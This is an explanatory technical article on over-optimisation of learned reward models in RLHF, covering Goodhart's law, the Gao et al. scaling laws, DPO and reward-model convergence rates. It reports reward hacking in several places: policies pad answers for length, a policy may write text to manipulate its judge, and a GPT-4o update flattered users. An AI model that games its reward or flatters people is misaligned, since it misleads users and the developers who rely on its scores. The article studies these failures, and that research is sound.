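# Over-optimisation of learned reward models in RLHF, and how the reward model's convergence rate limits it

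## What is a learned reward model, and what does it mean to over-optimise one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. People compare pairs of the model's responses. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any response, and an optimiser then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model is only an estimate of what people want, made from a finite amount of data. If optimisation continues for long enough, the responses can get worse even as their scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimisation.

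RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision in late 2026, describes it as one stage in a longer process of "post-training". Some developers now replace human labellers with an AI judge, which leaves the mathematics unchanged. Others use a program that checks whether a calculation or a piece of code is right. Such a checker does not learn from comparisons, so there is no question of how much data it needs. Models can exploit checkers too, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

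### From comparisons to scores

RLHF starts from a language model already trained to follow instructions, usually by imitating answers that people wrote. The model is a policy, meaning that for a prompt x it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y. The starting version is the reference policy, π_ref. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt and ask a person which is better, because choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgements. A user asked whether the models knew who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking recent sources. The user preferred the second answer.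 Each such judgement is called a comparison, and M is the number of comparisons.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how choices depend on quality. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, people choose each half the time. If the reward for y₁ is higher by 1, people choose it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88% of the time. Under this model the labels are noisy, because some people will pick the worse response even when the two clearly differ in quality.

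The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that yields a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the logistic loss, averaged over the M comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Suppose developers freeze the whole network except the last layer, so that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. The problem is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu and colleagues point out. A language model with 7 billion parameters typically supplies about 4,000 such features. The simplification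 is useful because statisticians know a good deal about how fast logistic regression approaches the truth, and much less about how fast an entire neural network does.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged. A score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and anyone measuring a reward model's error must first fix a zero point. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the first careful measurement of over-optimisation, did this by shifting each model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

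The learned model's score is called the proxy reward, and the true reward it stands for is called the gold reward. In real use, nobody observes the gold reward directly. Most experimenters therefore replace human labellers with a larger, fixed reward model, which lets them compute the "true" score of any response.

### Two ways to optimise

With a reward model in hand, developers can change the language model's weights by reinforcement learning (RL): sample responses, score them, and make the high-scoring ones more probable. Left unchecked, this can carry the policy into repetitive or nonsensical text, so developers usually subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy. They maximise

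E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty and the distance is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], averaged over responses y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is the average increase in log-probability, from the reference policy to the new policy, of the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gave. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Researchers write K for a divergence budget and often plot results against its square root, d.

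The penalised problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few lines:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The objective turns out to equal β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The policy affects only the second term, and that term is best when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. This ideal policy is the exponential tilt: the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of the scaled reward. At β = 1, a response that scores one point above another gains a factor of 2.7 on it. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. Mistakes in the score go through the same exponential, so at β = 0.1 a response that the reward model overrates by half a point gains a factor of nearly 150 that it did not earn. Real training only approximates the tilt. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation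 (PPO), takes many small steps towards it and may stop well short.

Best-of-N needs no further training of the policy. One draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This procedure is also a policy, in that it gives each response some probability, and its divergence from the reference has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

The formula above follows from ranking each response by the share of reference responses that score below it. The rank u of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, and the rank of the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-N draws gives the formula. It equals 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats, at N = 100 and 5.9 nats at N = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws per prompt.

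*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is an upper bound. In the paper's counterexample, there are only two possible responses, equally likely. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close when the N draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the paper's bound on the error is below 0.02 nats at N = 100. The formula should therefore be accurate for answers of a paragraph or more, but it can be badly wrong for yes-or-no questions.

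### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Both procedures select for the proxy reward, so both are subject to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, each of which has a counterpart in reward models.

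- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise. The winner of a best-of-100 draw tends to be a response that the reward model overrates.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, and the reward model goes on rewarding length far beyond the lengths it was trained on.
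- Causal: proxy and goal rise together because of something else, and raising the proxy directly leaves the goal where it was. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model gives credit for length, and the policy pads.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals works on the proxy. A sufficiently capable policy could write text meant to manipulate the reward model.

The examples about length come from Gao and colleagues, who had seen optimised policies give very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to show the adversarial kind, and warned that their results might not hold once it appeared. In 2026, Wang and colleagues treated manipulation of the judge as a standard category of failure.

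### Shortfall, plateau and decline

Regressional error is unavoidable whenever the proxy is imperfect, but it need not do any harm. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then for every point of proxy reward gained, the expected gold reward rises by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has a third of the variance of the gold reward, a gain of 4 points in the proxy means a gain of 3 points in the gold reward. This is a shortfall, because the gold reward rises by less than the proxy predicts. The gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does, so stopping earlier would have made the result worse.

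Over-optimisation is the stronger claim that, across a series of policies optimised progressively harder against the same reward model, the average proxy reward keeps rising after the average gold reward starts to fall. An over-optimised policy has a lower gold reward than the best earlier policy in the series, but it may still be better than the reference policy it started from. As Gao and colleagues observed, normal independent noise cannot produce such a fall, so it is evidence of noise with some other distribution or of one of the other Goodhart mechanisms. They mainly suspected extremal Goodhart.

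A plateau lies between the two, where further optimisation neither helps nor hurts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the plateau a weak Goodhart's law and the decline a strong one. Manheim and Garrabrant apply "overoptimization" to any further optimisation that is "ineffective or harmful", which covers both. The narrower sense, a fall in gold reward, is more useful for deciding when to stop, since continuing on a plateau mainly wastes computation.

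Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy has become better at earning proxy reward on new prompts as well as old ones. In *Lecture 9* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert concludes that the problem is one of measurement and has nothing to do with generalisation. This seems right about the policy but too strong about the reward model, which may be wrong because it generalises poorly from too few comparisons.

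The textbook separates the sources of error along these lines, following a 2023 talk by John Schulman. Approximation error remains when no setting of the reward model's weights can fit people's preferences. Estimation error comes from fitting those weights to a limited sample. Optimisation error arises later, in training the policy. Collecting more comparisons reduces estimation error but not approximation error, and it can't correct labels that measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that agreed with almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards, and offline benchmark results had looked good. With ten times as many ratings, the reward signal would presumably have better predicted who clicks thumbs-up and still produced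 the same flattery.

### Three things "convergence" can mean

Papers on RLHF use the word "convergence" for several processes that have little to do with one another.

A reward model converges, in the statistical sense, when its error falls as the number of comparisons, M, grows. The usual measure of error is ε², the mean squared gap between proxy and gold reward on responses from a stated distribution. If ε² falls in proportion to 1/M, collecting ten times as many comparisons divides ε² by 10 and the typical error ε by about 3.2.

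Engineers more often use "convergence" to mean that the training loss has stopped falling as the optimiser takes more steps through a fixed set of comparisons. A reward model can converge in this sense and still be far from the gold reward. Gao and colleagues compared the effects of more passes and more data. Going through the same data four times instead of once did not change the gold reward after optimisation, while a single pass through four times as much data improved it substantially. According to Lambert, most developers make only one pass because repetition encourages overfitting.

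Work on RL algorithms uses the term in a third way, for the speed at which a policy raises its reward during training. That speed depends on the optimiser, the accuracy of the scores, and how widely they spread across responses. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of RL steps. A faster optimiser sooner reaches both a high proxy reward and any point where the gold reward starts to fall.

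From here on, the main subject is the statistical convergence rate, meaning how fast error falls with M, because it bears most directly on over-optimisation. Optimisation raises the probability of responses with high scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Smaller errors leave less to gain from overrated responses, so a policy should be able to move further before errors account for most of its gains. A given M should therefore support a certain budget K, and that budget should grow faster with each new batch of labels if the convergence rate is faster.

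This argument assumes that more comparisons can remove the remaining error. It also assumes that the error is small on the responses an optimised policy produces. However, comparisons usually come from responses typical of the reference policy, and a low ε² on those guarantees little about the unusual ones the optimised policy learns to produce.

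## What happens to true quality as a policy is optimised harder against a fixed reward model?

To find the point where the gold reward starts to fall, researchers need the true scores of many policies, each optimised a little harder than the last. Human labels are too expensive for that, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. Most later work on over-optimisation starts from their 2022 results.

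### The 2022 experiment

The stand-in, or gold model, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, already trained on human-written demonstrations, answered a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of its answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the other 10,000 for measuring validation loss, the logistic loss on comparisons that a model has not trained on. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller ones because they did little better than chance.

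The response with the higher gold score always won, so the labels had no noise. (Drawing the labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence gave noisier results.) The researchers also rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 means an improvement of one standard deviation over the starting policy's average. They then optimised against each proxy by best-of-N and by PPO without a KL penalty, recording the proxy and gold scores throughout. Under both methods, the average gold reward rose and then fell.

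Results vary a lot between prompts, and the curves are smooth only after averaging over many of them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 draws was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a remark about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, since it scored this remark above the correct answer, and the experiment measures loss of quality only by the gold model's scores.

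### Two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two short formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive constants fitted to the measured curves, with different values for the two methods. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty.

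There is a theoretical reason to expect gold reward to rise in proportion to d. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling for the case where gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For a policy within K nats of the reference, a standard inequality limits the gain in gold reward to K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With σ = 1, even a policy optimised against a perfect reward model could therefore gain no more than 1.41d. With an imperfect reward model, the gain falls further below this limit as d grows, and the β term describes by how much.

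The researchers chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-N up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. In terms of d, however, this extended the range by only about 30%.

The RL law has weaker support. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing the RL curves, then checked that a fit to the early part of each curve predicted the later part. It can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but this version extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the logarithm with a power of d adds a third constant, and the best fits made the power so small that the curve was close to the logarithmic one. The logarithm is best treated as a convenient summary of the range the experiment covered. Gao and colleagues still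 used it to predict the benefit of retraining the reward model at intervals, which required further assumptions.

They had less success fitting the proxy reward, which grew roughly in line with d but didn't match any simple formula they tried. This is awkward in practice because developers can see only the proxy reward curve, not the true one.

Gao and colleagues also connected the constants to variants of Goodhart's law, attributing the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional error, and β mostly to extremal error. This split is reasonable for best-of-N but harder to defend for RL. Measuring the divergence in bits instead of nats adds a constant to log d, which moves part of the β term into α. Because α depends on the choice of unit, its difference from the proxy's slope can hardly measure how much regressional error there is.

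### Where the peak lies

Each law implies a distance at which to stop. For best-of-N, the slope of the gold reward is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at

d = α/2β,

where the gold reward is α²/4β. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Past the peak, the gold reward falls back to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the peak distance and four times the divergence. Beyond that, the policy is worse than the one it started from.

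For RL, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. The peak is therefore at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

and the gold reward there is β times that distance. All of the gain is gone at 2.7 times the peak distance.

Suppose α = 1, and a better reward model lowers β from 0.2 to 0.1.

| Law | β | Peak distance d | Divergence at the peak | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 |
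| Best-of-N | 0.1 | 5 | 25 nats | 2.5 |
| RL | 0.2 | 55 | about 3,000 nats | 11 |
| RL | 0.1 | 8,100 | about 66 million nats | 810 |

Under best-of-N, halving β doubles both the safe distance and the peak reward. Here, the number of draws needed to reach the peak rises from about 1,400 per prompt to about 200 billion, so with the better reward model a developer would run out of computing power long before over-optimising.

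The RL peak is very sensitive to the ratio α/β because it depends exponentially on that ratio. This is why the RL figures reach millions of nats, which is unrealistic as a forecast because no real training run moves a policy that far. The peak is also sensitive at more plausible values of β. With α still at 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the RL peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the peak reward from 1.8 to 3.1. A small error in estimating β would shift the recommended stopping point just as far, so a developer who uses a fitted RL curve to choose a safe KL budget needs a very good fit.

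### What moves the peak

The clearest results concern the size of the reward model. With the policy and the 90,000 comparisons held fixed, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, for both RL and best-of-N. For RL, α was nearly the same at every size, so β alone described the improvement. For best-of-N, α also changed smoothly. These trends were roughly linear in the logarithm of the parameter count, which let the researchers predict the peak gold reward for different sizes of reward model.

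The amount of training data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising against them improved true quality by almost nothing. Above that threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger proxies did not cross the threshold much earlier than the small ones, though. Gao and colleagues noted that this contradicted other results inside OpenAI and might be specific to their set-up.

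The researchers also checked whether the small datasets failed only because they gave too few training steps. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the validation loss to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 comparisons, which takes as many steps as those four passes, brought it to 0.655. The gold reward after optimisation followed the same pattern. The researchers chose these dataset sizes to fall on either side of the threshold, so the result is weak evidence about whether a second pass would help someone with 100,000 comparisons.

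More data generally raised the gold reward and narrowed the gap between proxy and gold, but α and β did not follow a clean trend in the number of comparisons, as they had in the number of parameters. The 2022 paper therefore gives no rule for how far a policy can safely move for a given M. Aouad and colleagues published the first law linking the amount of data to the achievable reward in 2026.

Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whether the loss came from a large model trained on little data or a small one trained on a lot. They plotted validation loss against the gold reward of best-of-1,000 and described the result as "weak evidence" for the guess. The plot covers only one level of optimisation, and two reward models that do equally well at 6 nats could still yield different gold rewards at 10.

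The researchers compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, first against a reward model with 12 million parameters and then against one with 3 billion. The larger policy started from better answers and gained less from optimisation. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same, so it didn't seem to exploit the reward model's flaws any sooner. With only two policy sizes, this is weak evidence that policy size doesn't affect over-optimisation.

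Finally, they varied the KL penalty in RL, which makes the policy settle at some distance from its starting point instead of continuing to move away. At any given distance, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so adding a penalty had the same effect on true quality as stopping the run early. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers warned that the finding could depend heavily on their training settings.

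*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models and found a compatible result. For PPO against a single reward model, a penalty strong enough to prevent the decline also significantly reduced the gold reward achieved. A penalty that only stopped the policy early would have the same effect if it did so before gold reward peaked.

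### Why KL divergence cannot compare RL with best-of-N

In these experiments, RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward peaked at a much larger divergence. Peaking at a larger divergence does not show that RL is the safer method.

KL divergence counts every change in the policy, even those that don't affect quality. Suppose a policy used to open its answers with two equally good phrases, each half the time, and now always uses the first. The divergence rises by 0.69 nats, and the reward stays the same. RL makes many small changes of this kind as it adjusts the weights, and they add up over a response. If the average shift is 0.05 nats per token (a word or part of one), a 200-token answer has moved by 10 nats, as far as with best-of-60,000. Best-of-N only picks among responses that the reference policy already produces, and its divergence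 comes from picking the one with the highest proxy score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter a policy's behaviour greatly while adding little KL.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, best-of-N and RL looked much more alike. RL had the larger gap between proxy and gold at first, but then reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward. A divergence budget therefore means little unless the optimisation method is also stated, since ten nats is a great deal for best-of-N and may be very little for PPO.

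### The same curve without a separate reward model

Many developers have replaced RL with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons. Solving the exponential-tilt formula for the reward shows that a given policy is optimal when the reward equals the penalty strength times log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the two responses in a comparison share a prompt, so DPO can use the rest of the expression in place of a reward model's score in the logistic loss and adjust the policy's own weights. The policy then contains an implicit reward model, and there is no separate reward model to exploit.

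The decline still appears. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 92,000 comparisons. They tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same expression. They trained with each method at seven penalty strengths, since a weaker penalty lets the policy move further. Instead of using a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

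Win rates mostly rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Under weak penalties, most runs peaked in the first quarter of a single pass through the data and then got worse. At that point the model had not yet seen any comparison twice, so memorising repeated examples can't be the cause. The exception was IPO with the largest model, which showed little or no decline. The researchers found a similar rise and fall for DPO and SLiC with a different model, Gemma2-2B, on a dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

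Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the shape of the best-of-N law, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a single hump in the curve of quality against d, but don't distinguish between the two formulas.

Model size mattered more here than it had for Gao and colleagues' policies. Under the same penalties, the smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and performed worst, and its performance began to decline almost immediately. This need not conflict with the 2022 results, in which larger reward models helped, because a larger policy in DPO is also a larger reward model.

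Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how weakly the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons. One person preferred the first response to the second, and another had the opposite preference. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy treats those two responses equally. A policy can do this by splitting its probability between them, or by putting almost all of it on the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny part of all possible text, so training can push probability towards unjudged responses without increasing the loss. All three methods did this in a small artificial task with one comparison.

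Correcting for length did not remove the hump, so longer summaries were not the whole problem. Within each model size, how accurately the implicit reward model predicted preferences had no visible relation to the win rate, which is further reason to doubt validation loss as a guide.

However, DPO is an imperfect parallel to the original experiment. A longer run or a weaker penalty changes the implicit reward along with the policy, so there is no fixed reward model. The hump shows that learning from a finite set of comparisons can lead to over-optimisation even without RL, but it doesn't isolate the effect of optimising harder against a fixed set of errors.

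### Tests on other models

Coste and colleagues' repetition is closer to the original. They used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion that other researchers had trained on human preferences. They ran best-of-N up to 12,500 draws, about 8.4 nats. Their main change was to flip a quarter of the labels in one version of the experiment, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. Over-optimisation occurred with both clean and noisy labels, so it does not depend on noise-free labels like those Gao and colleagues used. The reproduction was qualitative and did not test the formulas.

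Aouad and colleagues ran a much larger version in 2026, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. They took only the highest gold reward from each optimisation curve, because they wanted to know how that peak depends on the number of comparisons. Their theorem accounts for the early rise with d, but their fits don't determine the curve's shape after the peak.

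*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a proof that supports there being only one peak. It covers families of policies, such as best-of-N, in which a single setting controls how strongly the policy favours the proxy reward. Under fairly general conditions on the family, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once as that setting increases, though the theorem does not give the setting at which this happens. A developer who saw the gold reward start to fall could therefore stop looking for a better setting further on.

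Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a hump without using KL divergence. In *RePO*, they trained models of 8 and 9 billion parameters with a relative of DPO that ignores a comparison once the policy favours the chosen response by more than a set margin. As they raised the margin, the win rate on a standard benchmark rose and then fell. They suggest the average margin as a simpler gauge of over-optimisation, because computing it doesn't require a reference policy.

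The result about policy size may also have an exception. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges that pick the better of two stories instead of scoring each one. The policy wrote new stories throughout training, and a separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, was the gold standard. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before choosing, policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended at about 460 steps. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and an 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

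This need not contradict Gao and colleagues, whose two policies peaked at nearly the same point, because they measured that point in nats and Raychev and colleagues measured it in training steps. The larger policies may have moved further with each step, although in the 2022 experiment the larger policy moved less. The divergence records can't settle the question, because smoothing had altered some of them and it is uncertain how others were processed. For the same reason, Raychev and colleagues declined to derive a safe divergence from them.

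## How fast does a reward model's error fall as preference data grows?

Preference data usually include each response in only one comparison, so M comparisons typically involve 2M different responses. Scoring n items separately takes at least about n log n comparisons, so these data are too sparse to estimate a separate score for each response. Chatbot leaderboards can have enough data to score each chatbot separately. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one with 130 chatbots and 1.7 million comparisons. A reward model can learn only because responses share features, so what it learns from one response applies to others. Its convergence rate therefore depends on how many features matter and how complicated their relation to the reward is.

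### The linear case

In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of p fixed features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ lists the features and θ their weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give a convergence theorem for this case. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training picks the weights θ̂, within a size limit, that make the observed choices most probable. Let z be the difference between the two responses' features in a comparison, and let Σ be the average of the matrix zzᵀ over all M comparisons. If every weight affects at least some of the comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

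√((θ̂ − θ)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ)) ≤ C · √((p + log(1/δ)) / (γ²M)),

where C is a constant and γ depends on the range of the rewards. Otherwise, the theorem needs a small extra term.

The left side is the error in the weights, measured in a norm weighted by the data. It equals the root-mean-square error in the predicted score gap between two responses, taken over the comparisons in the dataset. The squared error falls in proportion to p/M. If the two responses to each prompt are independent draws from one policy, and the errors average zero on each prompt, the squared error is about twice ε². No estimator can improve on the order of the bound.

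A rough calculation gives the p/M rate, where p is the number of features and M is the number of comparisons. When people choose the first response with probability q, one label carries information q(1−q) about the score gap, which is highest, at 1/4, when q is 1/2. If most choices are close to even, M comparisons leave a mean squared error of about 4p/M. With 4,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, that is 0.16, or a typical error of 0.4 in the gap. A million comparisons would reduce the typical error to 0.13.

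For InstructGPT, labellers ranked several responses at once, and OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs. Zhu and colleagues prove that this method also converges, but their error bound falls with the number of rankings. The six pairs from a ranking of four responses are not independent, so counting them as six comparisons would be optimistic.

### A feature that rarely varies

Suppose the reward depends only on whether an answer is formal and whether it contains a table. In the data, the two responses in a pair always differ in formality, but in only one pair in 1,000 does one response contain a table and the other not. Assume again that choices are close to even and M is 100,000.

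The error in a feature's weight is about 2/√n, where n is the number of comparisons in which the two answers differ in that feature. For formality, n is 100,000 and the error is 0.006. For tables, n is 100 and the error is 0.2, about 32 times as large. The two features still contribute equally to the mean squared error, because the error for tables affects only one pair in 1,000. The typical error over the dataset is 0.009, even though the score of every answer with a table may be off by 0.2.

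More data of the same kind reduces both errors at the same rate, so their ratio stays at 32. Cutting the error for tables to 0.06 would take 900,000 more random comparisons, or 900 more in which only one answer has a table. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing pairs with feature differences that earlier comparisons covered poorly.

If a feature never differs within a pair, its weight stays unknown however large M becomes. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, say that real high-dimensional data rarely meet the coverage conditions needed to recover every weight.

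### Why a wide range of rewards slows learning

The constant γ in the theorem is

γ = 1 / (2 + e^R + e^(−R)),

where R is the largest reward that the limits on features and weights allow. This is the information q(1−q) in one label when the score gap is R. It equals 0.25 at R = 0, 0.105 at R = 2 and 0.0025 at R = 6.

With a reward gap of 6, people pick the worse response about once in 400 comparisons, and with a gap of 7, about once in 1,100. A hundred labels will probably all agree in either case, so they barely help distinguish the two gaps. Sun and colleagues find the same effect for neural reward models, where dividing by q(1−q) turns a small error in a predicted probability into a large error in a reward gap.

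The theorem probably overstates how many more comparisons are needed when R is larger. Its bound on squared error contains 1/γ², so raising R from 2 to 6 multiplies the comparisons needed for the same guarantee by about 1,800. By the rough calculation above, the factor would be about 43 even if every pair had the largest possible gap, and most pairs have a smaller one.

A few labels are enough to show which of two responses is better when they differ greatly in quality, and best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks responses. Sun and colleagues argue from this that a reward model need only rank responses correctly. RL with a KL penalty also requires accurate reward differences, because its optimal policy weights responses by the exponential of their scaled reward.

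Very close pairs aren't ideal either, since their labels are nearly random. If one can choose how much a feature differs within a pair, the most informative difference for estimating the feature's weight is one that gives a reward gap of about 2.4, where people prefer the higher-reward response 92% of the time.

### Neural reward models

When developers train the whole network, the theory assumes only that the reward is a smooth function of p inputs, such as the numbers in a text embedding. The reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. The smoothness s is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the function before it becomes jagged.

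Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the squared error of a suitably sized network falls at least as fast as M^(−s/(p+2s)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Sun and colleagues obtain a faster rate, M^(−s/(p+s)), which improves to M^(−2s/(p+2s)) if near-certain preferences are rare enough. Their result for rewards covers a large part of the input space but not all, and it assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. The table compares these rates for p = 10 and s = 2.

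| Setting | Squared error falls like | Factor of extra data that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward, fixed features (Zhu and colleagues) | M^(−1) | 2 |
| Neural, near-certain preferences rare (Sun and colleagues) | M^(−2/7) | 11 |
| Neural, no such restriction (Sun and colleagues) | M^(−1/6) | 64 |
| Neural (Luo and colleagues) | M^(−1/7) | 128 |

These bounds are guarantees, and actual learning may be much faster. Luo and colleagues' bound never improves beyond M^(−1/2), however smooth the reward is, although a linear reward is perfectly smooth and achieves M^(−1). With 4,000 inputs instead of 10, their formula would require about 10^600 times as much data to halve the error. Reward models learn faster than that, so real rewards must have a simpler structure than smoothness alone implies. One likely reason, which Zhu and colleagues mention, is that meaningful text varies in far fewer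 independent ways than its number of features suggests.

Random labelling errors do not change the exponent, but they raise the amount of data needed. Flipping a quarter of the labels, as Coste and colleagues did, halves the signal in a close comparison, so reaching the same precision takes about four times as many labels. The Bradley–Terry model already produces considerable noise without these errors. When Aouad and colleagues drew 300,000 labels from it, 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels.

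Clear preferences also make errors in the scores less likely to change which response ranks first. Luo and colleagues bound regret, defined here as the gold reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimated score instead of the truly best one. Without any assumption about margins, their bound is a multiple of (ε²)^(1/3). The exponent rises from 1/3 towards 1 as the share of prompts where the top responses are nearly tied shrinks.

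Even without clear margins, an exponent of 1/2 is achievable, which is better than the 1/3 at which the margin theorem starts. The regret on a prompt can't exceed the sum of the errors on the two responses involved, and averaging this bound over prompts gives the 1/2. The margin theorem therefore improves on this result only when preferences are clear enough to push its exponent above 1/2.

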